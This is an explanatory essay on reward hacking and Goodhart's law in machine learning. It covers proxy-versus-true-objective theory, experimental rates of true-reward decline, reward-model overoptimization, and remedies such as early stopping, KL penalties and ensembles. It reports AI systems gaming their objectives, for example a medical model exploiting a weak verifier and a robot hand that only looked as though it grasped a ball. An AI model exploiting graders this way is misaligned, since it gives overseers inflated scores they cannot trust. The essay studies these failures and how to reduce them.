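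In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a rubric listed what a good answer should contain, and another language model, the verifier, decided which criteria the answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers. The researchers checked their AI judges against human experts, but only for part of the task.

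With a weak verifier, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. All three judges rejected a growing share of the medical criteria that the verifier newly marked as met, from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong verifier, the score was still rising when training ended. By these measures, the model trained with the weak verifier declined from its peak but did not end up worse than it started.

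Judges preferred the strong-verifier medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 2.9 lower for conciseness and 1.0 lower for overall quality. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized false or irrelevant statements. Training made the answers worse overall by the rubric-free ratings, even though the verifier usually applied the rubric correctly.

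Mahmoud and colleagues found that their AI judges agreed with medical and science experts on whether an answer met a particular criterion about as well as experts in other studies agree with each other. This doesn't show whether experts would also prefer the original model's answers overall, so the finding of net harm rests on the AI judges.

Human judges would not always be right about G either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, a problem their experiment leaves out. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

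## How often does maximizing a wrong objective lower the true one, and why?

Maximizing a wrong objective can lower the true one even when nobody makes a measurement error, because the two may compete for the same limited resource. Suppose someone divides an hour between two tasks, spending a share x on the first and y on the second, so that x + y = 1. The true value is G = √x + √y, so each task yields less per extra minute the more time it already gets. The proxy M = √x rewards only the first task:

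| Share of time on the first task, x | Proxy M | True value G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If x starts at 0.1, raising M also raises G at first, because the first task has had too little time. Beyond x = 0.5, each minute moved to the first task loses more on the second than it gains on the first. G is back at its starting value at x = 0.9 and ends below it at x = 1. Most of the decline happens between those two points, where G falls by 0.26 while M rises by only 0.05. If x starts at 0.5, raising M lowers G from the first step.

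### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this kind of trade-off into a general model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but every attribute uses up some of a limited resource. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

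Whether such a trade lowers the true value depends on each attribute's sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for the extra true value per extra unit of resource spent on it. In the example, at x = 0.1 the first task has a sensitivity of 1.58 and the second 0.53, so moving time to the first task raises the true value. The sensitivities are equal at x = 0.5. Beyond that point the second task's is higher, so moving more time to the first task lowers the true value.

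Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the true value falls without limit, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimizing the proxy then pushes the true value below any given level, provided that attribute's floor is low enough. The first condition holds if, for example, every attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, the true value and the resource use are both sums over the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

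In the example of the hour divided between two tasks, the loss is limited because the time spent on a task can't be negative. The loss can be unlimited if y is instead savings, which can turn into debt. Suppose G = 2 − exp(−x) − exp(−y), still with x + y = 1. G rises from 0.63 at x = 0 to a peak of 0.79 at x = 0.5, then falls to −0.85 at x = 2 and −52.6 at x = 5, where y is −4.

If every attribute has a fixed floor, the harm is limited, because the true value can't fall below what it would be with all of them at their floors. The theorem's "without limit" result describes what happens as the floor gets lower, so the size of the harm depends on how far the attributes that the proxy omits can deteriorate.

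Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system maximizes the proxy, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The result is a net harm, since the final total is lower than the initial 16. The final total would be the same if the proxy included any other two of the attributes.

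They write that this example meets the conditions of their theorem, but the loss in it is limited. Pushing diversity below zero would increase its square again, using up attention instead of freeing it, so the system gains nothing by going further. A proxy that included any three of the four attributes would avoid net harm here. The total would end at about 17.3, below its peak but above its starting value.

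### How realistic are the conditions?

The result in the time-budget example is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the two tasks had constant returns, with G = 2x + y, moving time to the first task would always raise the true value, so the proxy would be incomplete but harmless.

Whether G falls also depends on the starting point. Suppose the person at first spends a tenth of the hour on each task and wastes the rest. Full optimization of M still ends at x = 1 and y = 0, but G rises from 0.63 to 1.00. Maximizing a wrong objective can therefore leave people better off if it eliminates enough waste, even when the objective omits half of what they care about.

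The model also keeps the resource limit fixed, whereas a capable system might enlarge it. Suppose the person again starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, but optimization increases the total working time and puts all of it into the first task. G then ends at the square root of the total time, which exceeds the original 1.26 if the total has grown by more than 60%.

Diminishing returns and competition for resources are common, so the theorem describes a real danger. Its assumptions that optimization always goes as far as it can and that nobody ever revises the proxy are less plausible. The theorem guarantees net harm only when all its conditions hold, and we can't tell from it how often they do.

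### Thirty thousand experiments

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure how often the true objective falls when an agent maximizes a wrong one. It uses small decision problems in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and collects rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less.

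Some of the environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others had up to 512 randomly connected states, or were shaped like a branching tree. For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the true reward. They mixed the two in varying proportions to create ten proxies, ranging from very similar to the true reward to largely unrelated to it. They then calculated policies at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from almost random behavior to nearly the best behavior for the proxy.

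To measure a drop, they rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalized drop height is then:

highest true reward at any pressure − true reward at the highest pressure

Maximizing a wrong objective lowered the true one in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, although they write that the effect occurs "with high probability" in a wide range of environments.

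An experiment counts as a drop if the true reward ends below its peak, even if it ends above its starting value. One in which the true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then slips to 0.79 counts the same as one that ends at 0.20. Any experiment that ends below its starting value also ends below its peak, so at most 19.3% of these experiments ended worse than they began. The starting point, however, was almost random behavior, which is easy to beat.

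The drops also seem to have been small on average. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to results from follow-up experiments on randomly connected environments. It gives an average drop of about 0.03 for proxies unrelated to the true reward, and less for more similar ones. In the main study, the sizes of the drops roughly followed an exponential distribution, so most were small and a few were large.

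The number of states had no detectable effect on the size of the drop, including in a repeat with larger environments. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a reason to worry about more realistic problems, but it is weak evidence, because adding states to a randomly connected environment doesn't make it more like traffic or conversation.

### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues also explain the drops geometrically. Each policy takes each action in each state with some frequency, again with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Moving the point in that direction raises the policy's value as measured by that reward function.

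The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The faces exist because frequencies can't be negative and because time spent in one state can't be spent in another.

The angle between the directions of two rewards measures how similar they are, ignoring any part of a reward that no policy can affect. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At 90 degrees, moving in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest leaves the true reward unchanged.

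Suppose training starts from a policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and must turn to follow it in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

A flat polygon shows exactly when it does. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and a line pointing straight out through the edge. If the edge turns the path away from the true reward, one unit of movement has these effects:

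| | Change in proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edge | 1 | cos θ |
| Along the edge | sin φ | sin(φ − θ) |

The true reward falls along the edge if θ is larger than φ. With θ = 60° and φ = 30°, it rises by 0.5 per unit of distance before the edge and falls by 0.5 per unit along it. If the path covers one unit before the edge and half a unit along it, the true reward ends 0.25 above its starting value, a decline from its peak of 0.5. If the path instead covers two units along the edge, the true reward ends 0.5 below its starting value, which is net harm. If the proxy is more similar to the true reward, with θ = 20°, the true reward keeps rising along the edge, though more slowly than before.

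The risk grows as optimization continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. Each new edge therefore tends to have a smaller φ, which a given θ is more likely to exceed. In more than two dimensions, θ > φ is necessary but not sufficient for the true reward to fall at a face.

The true reward here is a plain sum, without the diminishing returns of the time-budget example, and it falls because of the limits on what a policy can do. The explanation doesn't depend on noise either, so collecting more data about the same proxy would not prevent the fall. Karwowski and colleagues use an upper limit on θ to work out when to stop optimizing the proxy. They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path, although their argument concerns problems much simpler than training a large neural network.

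### Can a proxy be guaranteed safe?

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxy guarantees that optimizing it will never lower the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks the worse of two policies higher. When all policies are considered, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

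The geometry makes the reason clear. Let p and g be arrows of length 1 that point toward higher proxy reward and higher true reward, with an angle θ between them. Starting from a policy inside the polytope, move a little in the direction p − g. In proportion to the size of the step:

change in proxy = 1 − cos θ  
change in true reward = cos θ − 1

Whenever the angle between the proxy and the true reward isn't zero, some changes to the policy raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because those sets still leave room to move in every direction.

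When there are only finitely many policies to choose from, some proxies can be guaranteed never to rise while the true reward falls. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since it never ranks two combinations in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

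If the robot can act at random, the guarantee for the two-room proxy no longer holds. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and nothing else, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true objective, so the worse robot gets the higher proxy score.

Skalse and colleagues also state that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different behaviors, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' points not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

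Training on a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lower the true reward. The proof uses a step in the direction p − g, but training on the proxy moves in the direction p, which at first raises the true reward whenever θ is below 90 degrees. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Their result shows that nearly every imperfect proxy lacks a guarantee against lowering the true reward, but not how many lower it in practice.

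### What the 19.3% can support

Karwowski and colleagues estimate fairly precisely how often maximizing a wrong objective lowers the true one in their mixture of problems. Their 30,400 experiments are not independent, because ten proxies share each environment and true reward, and each proxy appears under two training methods. The experiments therefore come from about 1,520 separate draws of an environment and true reward. Even if all 20 experiments in each draw had the same result, the standard error would be about one percentage point.

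The larger problem is that the measured rate depends on the mixture of proxies tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maximizing a proxy lowers the true reward for 5% of proxies that are similar to it and 40% of dissimilar ones. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 22.5%. If nine in ten proxies were similar, it would be 8.5% in the same environments. Nobody knows what share of the objectives that developers actually use are similar to the true one.

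The rate in practice may be lower or higher. Developers try to choose proxies that resemble their goals, which should make drops rarer than with random mixtures. But they also tend to leave out attributes that are hard to measure, which can greatly lower the true objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The 19.3% figure is good evidence that a wrong objective can cause declines in many kinds of small problem, even without sampling error. It doesn't estimate how often real AI systems get worse, and because most of the experiments had no drop, it doesn't support the claim that a decline is nearly universal.

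### Larger environments

Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement in larger environments. An earlier paper, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), tested nine flawed proxies in four environments, and the true reward dropped for five of them. In four cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly as its model grew larger, so tests on smaller models might have given little warning. Five out of nine is a higher share than 19.3%, but the researchers built these proxies by hand to be wrong in particular ways. One kind gives the wrong relative weights to things the true reward includes, such as commute time and acceleration in traffic.

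Laidlaw and colleagues found net harm, measured against an existing policy, in four more realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training with human feedback. These results show that net harm isn't confined to toy problems, but not how common it is, because they drew on environments that researchers already used to study reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' baselines are also harder to beat than the almost random behavior in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

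In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), experts examined 2,156 episodes of agents at work, some of them in Atari video games and simulated robotics, and judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking. The rate was 28.7% in the Atari games and 16.2% in the robotics tasks. The overall rate is close to the earlier percentage, but it is a share of episodes, whereas the earlier one is the share of proxies for which more optimization lowered the true reward. An agent can exploit a loophole in one episode while its average performance keeps improving, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

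## Which remedies for overfitting still work when the objective is wrong?

The remedies that still work use some information about the goal itself, such as a sample of true scores or a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the goal. Most remedies for overfitting use only held-out data, which contain the same mistake as the training data when the objective is wrong.

Sohl-Dickstein lists six remedies: better proxies, penalties on unusual parameters, random noise, early stopping, less capacity and more capacity. He hopes some will also help schools, markets and governments. What each remedy can do depends on whether it reduces sampling error (M − M∞) or the part of the discrepancy that more data can't remove (M∞ − G). An objective is wrong when M∞ − G is large for some models that training can reach.

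### Early stopping

In early stopping, developers check a validation score during training and stop when it gets worse, even if the training score is still improving. Sohl-Dickstein considers this the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It works because the validation images are a fresh sample from the population, so the score on them estimates G without being inflated by chance patterns the model has fitted in the training images.

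In the earlier example, pickups are 3% of the images, and the labels count them as cars although the developers want them counted as trucks. Partway through training, a network labels 99% of the other images correctly and calls pickups trucks, because they look like trucks. Its validation score is about 96%, and its true accuracy is about 99%. By the end of training it reproduces the labels perfectly, so its validation score is 100% and its true accuracy is 97%. The validation score rises throughout, so developers who watch it have no reason to stop training early.

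They could solve this problem by relabeling 1,000 validation images themselves. The later network would get about 30 of them wrong and the earlier one about 10, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Early stopping therefore needs true scores, but far fewer than training would need.

For language models trained directly on human comparisons, the training loss cannot replace true scores. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between the loss and the quality of their summaries.

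### Stopping without true scores

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for developers who can't measure the goal but can limit the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the angle is at most θ, they should stop when:

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the flat polygon described earlier, the gain along an edge is sin φ, so the rule stops training when θ is larger than φ, which is also when the true reward would fall. If φ is 30°, the gain along the edge is 0.5, half the largest possible gain. A developer who sets θ to 60° stops at the edge because sin 60° is 0.87, which is above 0.5, while one who sets it to 20° continues because sin 20° is 0.34, which is below 0.5.

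The rule prevented every drop in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the limit could fall, even though most would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Without the rule, only 19.3% of the experiments had a drop, and most of the drops seem to have been small. The rule therefore probably did more harm than good on average, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

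The researchers had also created both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Other developers would have to estimate it, for example from expert judgments of some of the agent's behavior. If they overestimate the angle, they stop training too early but still avoid a drop in the true reward. If they underestimate it, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the stopping rule.

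### Penalties and noise

A penalty can prevent harm from a wrong objective, but held-out data can't show how strong it should be. Take the earlier model with a single parameter w, where G = −(w − 1)², M = −(w − 3)² and training starts at w = 0. If developers subtract a penalty of λw² from M, training ends at:

w = 3/(1 + λ)

Without a penalty, training does net harm. With λ = 2, w ends at 1, where G is highest. But developers who choose λ by its effect on M, even on held-out data, will choose λ = 0.

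They could still avoid net harm without measuring G by using a strong penalty. Any λ above 0.5 leaves G higher than at the start, because the penalty keeps w close to its starting point, and small steps from there improve both M and G. If small steps already lowered G, a strong penalty would reduce the harm but not prevent it.

Noise often works like a penalty. Suppose a model predicts y as w × x, and developers add noise with mean 0 and variance s² to each input during training. The expected squared error on an example is then:

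(y − wx)² + s²w²

The noise has the same effect as a penalty on w², so developers face the same problem in choosing its strength. The noise makes chance patterns in the sample harder to fit, but it doesn't correct labels that are consistently wrong.

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests adding noise to the selection itself. A competitive school could make offers at random, with better odds for higher-ranked applicants, instead of taking only those at the top. This reduces the selection pressure, which limits the harm whatever is wrong with the ranking, as the bound derived earlier shows.

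Even penalizing a known flaw may not be enough. Language models trained on human comparisons tend to give longer and longer answers, so Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on length. Its win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have worsened the decline. At low KL divergence, it did worse than a model trained without the penalty.

### KL penalties

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximizes:

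average M − λ × KL

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score at any given KL was about the same. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, much like stopping training early.

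At a given KL, the KL penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings. If they hold more widely, choosing the penalty's weight, λ, amounts to choosing when to stop training, and developers need true scores to choose well.

A very small KL does limit the harm from any proxy. If G lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives:

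|change in average G| ≤ √(KL/2)

With a KL of 0.02, the average value of the goal can rise or fall by at most 0.1. With a KL of 2, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. Picking the best of 20 answers already produces a KL of about 2, so this guarantee is useless at the levels of optimization that developers usually want.

### How a small KL can hide a large error

Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit the proxy score if that score can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a language model can reach an enormous average score at almost no KL, while its average true value barely changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The argument has four steps:

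1. Change the starting model so that, with probability 10/t, it gives an answer that scores above t. Otherwise it behaves almost exactly as before.
2. The average score rises by about 10 or more, because a share 10/t of the answers now score at least t.
3. The KL is about (10/t) × ln((10/t)/P(M > t)), where P(M > t) is the chance that the starting model gives such an answer. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks toward zero as t grows.
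4. If G doesn't have heavy tails, so small a KL can't change its average much, so the true value stays close to where it started.

For example, compare a power law with P(M > t) = t^(−2.5), an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a normal distribution with standard deviation 1:

| Score t | Share of answers above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.8 | 9.7 | 500 |
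| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 | 500,000 |

Under the power law, the model gets its extra 10 points with almost no KL divergence, and the same method would work for 1,000 points or a million. Under the normal distribution, raising the average through rare extreme answers takes a very large KL divergence. The lowest-KL way to raise it is to shift the whole distribution by 10, which has a KL of 50.

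The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think both the score and the KL are more likely to grow without limit when λ is fixed, which could still improve G. They are more worried about developers who keep adjusting λ to hold the KL at a target. Training can then raise the score without increasing the KL, by making the rare answers more extreme and sacrificing quality elsewhere.

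Their reassuring result for light-tailed, independent errors also has a version for KL penalties. If G has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as λ shrinks toward zero. In that case, the penalty isn't what protects the goal. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with human feedback has worked so far.

A penalty based on a different distance would detect the rare extreme answers. To calculate the chi-squared divergence, divide each answer's new probability by its old one, subtract 1, square the result and average over the starting model's answers. In the power-law column, it grows from about 1,000 to about 32,000 as the KL shrinks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

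change in average G ≥ change in average M − (standard deviation of ξ) × √(chi-squared divergence)

The true value therefore improves whenever the gain in M exceeds the last term. To check this condition, developers need the standard deviation of ξ for the starting model's answers, which they could estimate from a sample of true scores. If the tail is so heavy that this standard deviation is infinite, the guarantee fails too.

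### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They ran both on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also ran Starling on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

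Since random sampling rarely finds extreme values, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, but the chat model had almost no chance of writing it. Giving that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL of about 13. With the same KL, a developer could instead pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers.

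These reward models therefore don't seem vulnerable to catastrophic Goodhart, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The tests also measured M rather than ξ. A light tail in M suggests a light tail in ξ, but the reassuring result also requires ξ to be independent of G, which the tests didn't establish.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. They tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty on the variance. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences and scored the results, as in the 2022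 experiments. In some tests, they reversed a random 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n, ensembles of small reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when some preferences were reversed. The two cautious methods, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing variance among its scores, led to no decline in gold score for n up to 12,500, but plain averaging did when some preferences were reversed. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty to prevent a decline, but 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its gold score.

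These are large gains, but the experiment did not test a wrong objective. The gold model supplied the preferences, so the reward models' errors came from limited data, randomly reversed preferences and small networks. Such errors differ between copies of the reward model, which lets an ensemble detect them.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used real human preferences and found smaller gains. The researchers pretrained a language model five times from different random starting points, then made five reward models from each version. On a summarization task, they used reward models to pick the best of up to 64 summaries and compared it with one from the starting model. A larger reward model preferred the picked summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when five with shared pretraining had, and 90% when five with separate pretraining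 had.

Reinforcement learning also exploited errors that all the reward models shared. In a task that rewarded helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, and models rewarded for factual accuracy left out numbers. The ensemble didn't prevent any of this, because all the reward models in it gave these changes higher scores.

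*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model scores lists two points too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were two points better. Only information from outside the ensemble can distinguish these cases.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more reward models. If J models have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this number of independent models:

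J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested all the combinations of five reward models on arithmetic problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models picked one. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The plain average of the scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat it. The ensemble's scores were considerably less inflated than a single model's, but its choices were not much better.

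Recent theory connects the different ways of being cautious. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from one formula, where r is a reward model's score and β sets the degree of caution:

cautious reward = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β))

The cautious reward is close to the average score when β is very large and close to the lowest score when β is near zero. In between, it is roughly the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose four models score an answer at 2 and one scores it at −3. The cautious reward is about 0.8 with β = 10 and about −1.4 with β = 1. But if all five models wrongly score the answer at 2, the cautious reward is 2 for any β.

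Other researchers have built caution into training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score method to training without a separate reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained against a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

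*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose features, as the reward model represents them, are unusual compared with the starting model's answers. Because this penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, it could in principle detect an error that they all share, provided the error leads to unusual answers. But it would also penalize answers that are unusual because they are better.

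### Better proxies and fresh labels

Improving the proxy is the only remedy on Sohl-Dickstein's list that directly reduces M∞ − G, but developers have to know what is wrong with the proxy. For the pickups, they only need to correct the labels. A reward model's mistakes are harder to find in advance, because they may appear only in answers that the language model hasn't yet learned to give.

Developers can therefore pause training, collect new human comparisons on the current model's answers, and train a new reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use their fitted curve to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL) in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score would be:

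d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The new labels add βd × ln k to the score. In the earlier invented example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.20, the score peaks at 0.90 with a single round, while four rounds over the same distance would reach about 2.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had not tested. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If people consistently prefer answers that only look right, fresh comparisons will repeat that preference.

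### Less capacity and more capacity

Reducing a model's capacity limits how closely it can fit accidents of its training data, and can also limit how far it exploits a wrong objective. But small models may rely more on crude features. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, answer length explained more of the smallest model's implied reward than of the larger models'. Length also explained more of the implied reward when a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to the starting model. Restricting a model can therefore make it depend more on a flaw such as a preference for long answers.

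Double descent shows that adding capacity can reduce sampling error even after a model fits all its training data exactly. A large enough network can fit an occasional mislabeled image without changing its predictions for most other images, because most of the labels are right and the network has learned the correct pattern around each mistake.

A wrong objective offers no such correct pattern. If the labels consistently count pickups as cars, a larger network will learn that rule more reliably, just as a longer training run did. More generally, a larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so the largest value of M∞ − G among the available models stays the same or grows. Larger models may still improve on everything the objective measures correctly, so they don't always do worse when the objective is wrong.

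The effect of adding capacity also depends on which model gets larger. A larger reward model can learn people's preferences more accurately, which improves the proxy, whereas a larger language model only changes what developers optimize against that proxy. Sohl-Dickstein notes that adding capacity works surprisingly well in machine learning, but he calls it a terrible idea to make institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals.

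| Remedy | What it needs to know | Effect on sampling error | Effect on a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better proxy or fresh labels | Where the proxy is wrong, or new labels that reflect the goal | More data reduce it | Corrects it if the new labels are right |
| Early stopping on held-out proxy scores | A fresh sample with the same labels | Limits the harm | May never stop training |
| Early stopping on true scores | A modest sample of true scores | Limits the harm | Can stop training near the peak |
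| Karwowski and colleagues' rule | A limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | Covers it only if the limit allows for it | Prevents a drop if the limit is right, but gives up reward |
| Penalties on parameters, or noise | The right strength, usually from held-out data | Reduce it | Can help, but held-out proxy scores can't set the strength |
| Random choice among high scorers | How much selection is safe | Reduces the harm by selecting less hard | Does the same |
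| KL penalty | The right strength, which requires true scores | Limits how far the model moves | Acts like early stopping, and can fail if scores have a heavy tail |
| Ensemble of reward models | Several models that make different errors | Reduces errors that the models don't share | Leaves errors that they share |
| Less capacity | The right size, usually from held-out data | Reduces it, but may make the model too simple | May limit exploitation or increase reliance on crude features |
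| More capacity | Nothing about the goal | Often reduces it if the model is large enough | Doesn't correct it, and may exploit it more fully |

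## Should net harm be expected by default?

Neither of the two main arguments for a general law shows that optimizing a proxy usually does net harm. Sohl-Dickstein argues by analogy from overfitting in machine learning to schools, science and politics. Maier and colleagues argue from what AI developers can't specify or measure, which supports caution better than it supports a prediction of net harm.

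### From classifiers to governments

The measurements don't support Sohl-Dickstein's broad claim that the goal improves and then gets worse as a proxy is optimized, mostly regardless of the goal, the proxy or the type of model. He calls this pattern "extremely general" in machine learning, but in one study, by Karwowski and colleagues, maximizing a wrong reward lowered the true one in only 19.3% of experiments.

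He then applies the idea to society. In one example, a country tries to speed up scientific progress by paying researchers a bonus for every publication, and gets papers that are wrong or trivial. In another, a country that wants leaders who serve the public picks those with the most support, and gets leaders who are mainly good at manipulating opinion. He calls these examples "possibly facile". Each describes a plausible way that optimizing a proxy could harm the goal, but he doesn't compare any of the outcomes with conditions before the optimization began, so the examples can't show net harm.

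He thinks efficiency is increasing almost everywhere, most commonly at something related but not identical to a good outcome, yet he also thinks the world seems to be getting better overall. That is hard to reconcile with a general law. He could reply that most of these proxies haven't reached their peak. But then nobody can use the law to predict what will happen with a particular proxy without first finding its peak.

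Every's *The Optimal Level of Optimization* (2023), a sympathetic popular summary, turns his claim into a warning against optimizing too hard for a goal. This leaves out the proxy, which is essential to the claim because successfully optimizing the goal itself can't make that goal worse.

### Did high-stakes tests reduce learning?

Standardized testing is Sohl-Dickstein's leading example outside machine learning. He argues that tests push schools to teach test-taking instead of broadly useful skills, and that this can make education worse overall. Unlike for most of his examples, there are measurements of something close to the goal.

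Score inflation is a rise in test scores beyond any rise in learning. Tes, an education magazine, credits the researcher Daniel Koretz with the first empirical study of it in the United States, in 1991. In an interview with NEA, a teachers' union, Koretz says studies often find that gains on the tests officials use to judge schools are three to six times as large as they should be. In some cases, scores rose a lot without any real gain in learning.

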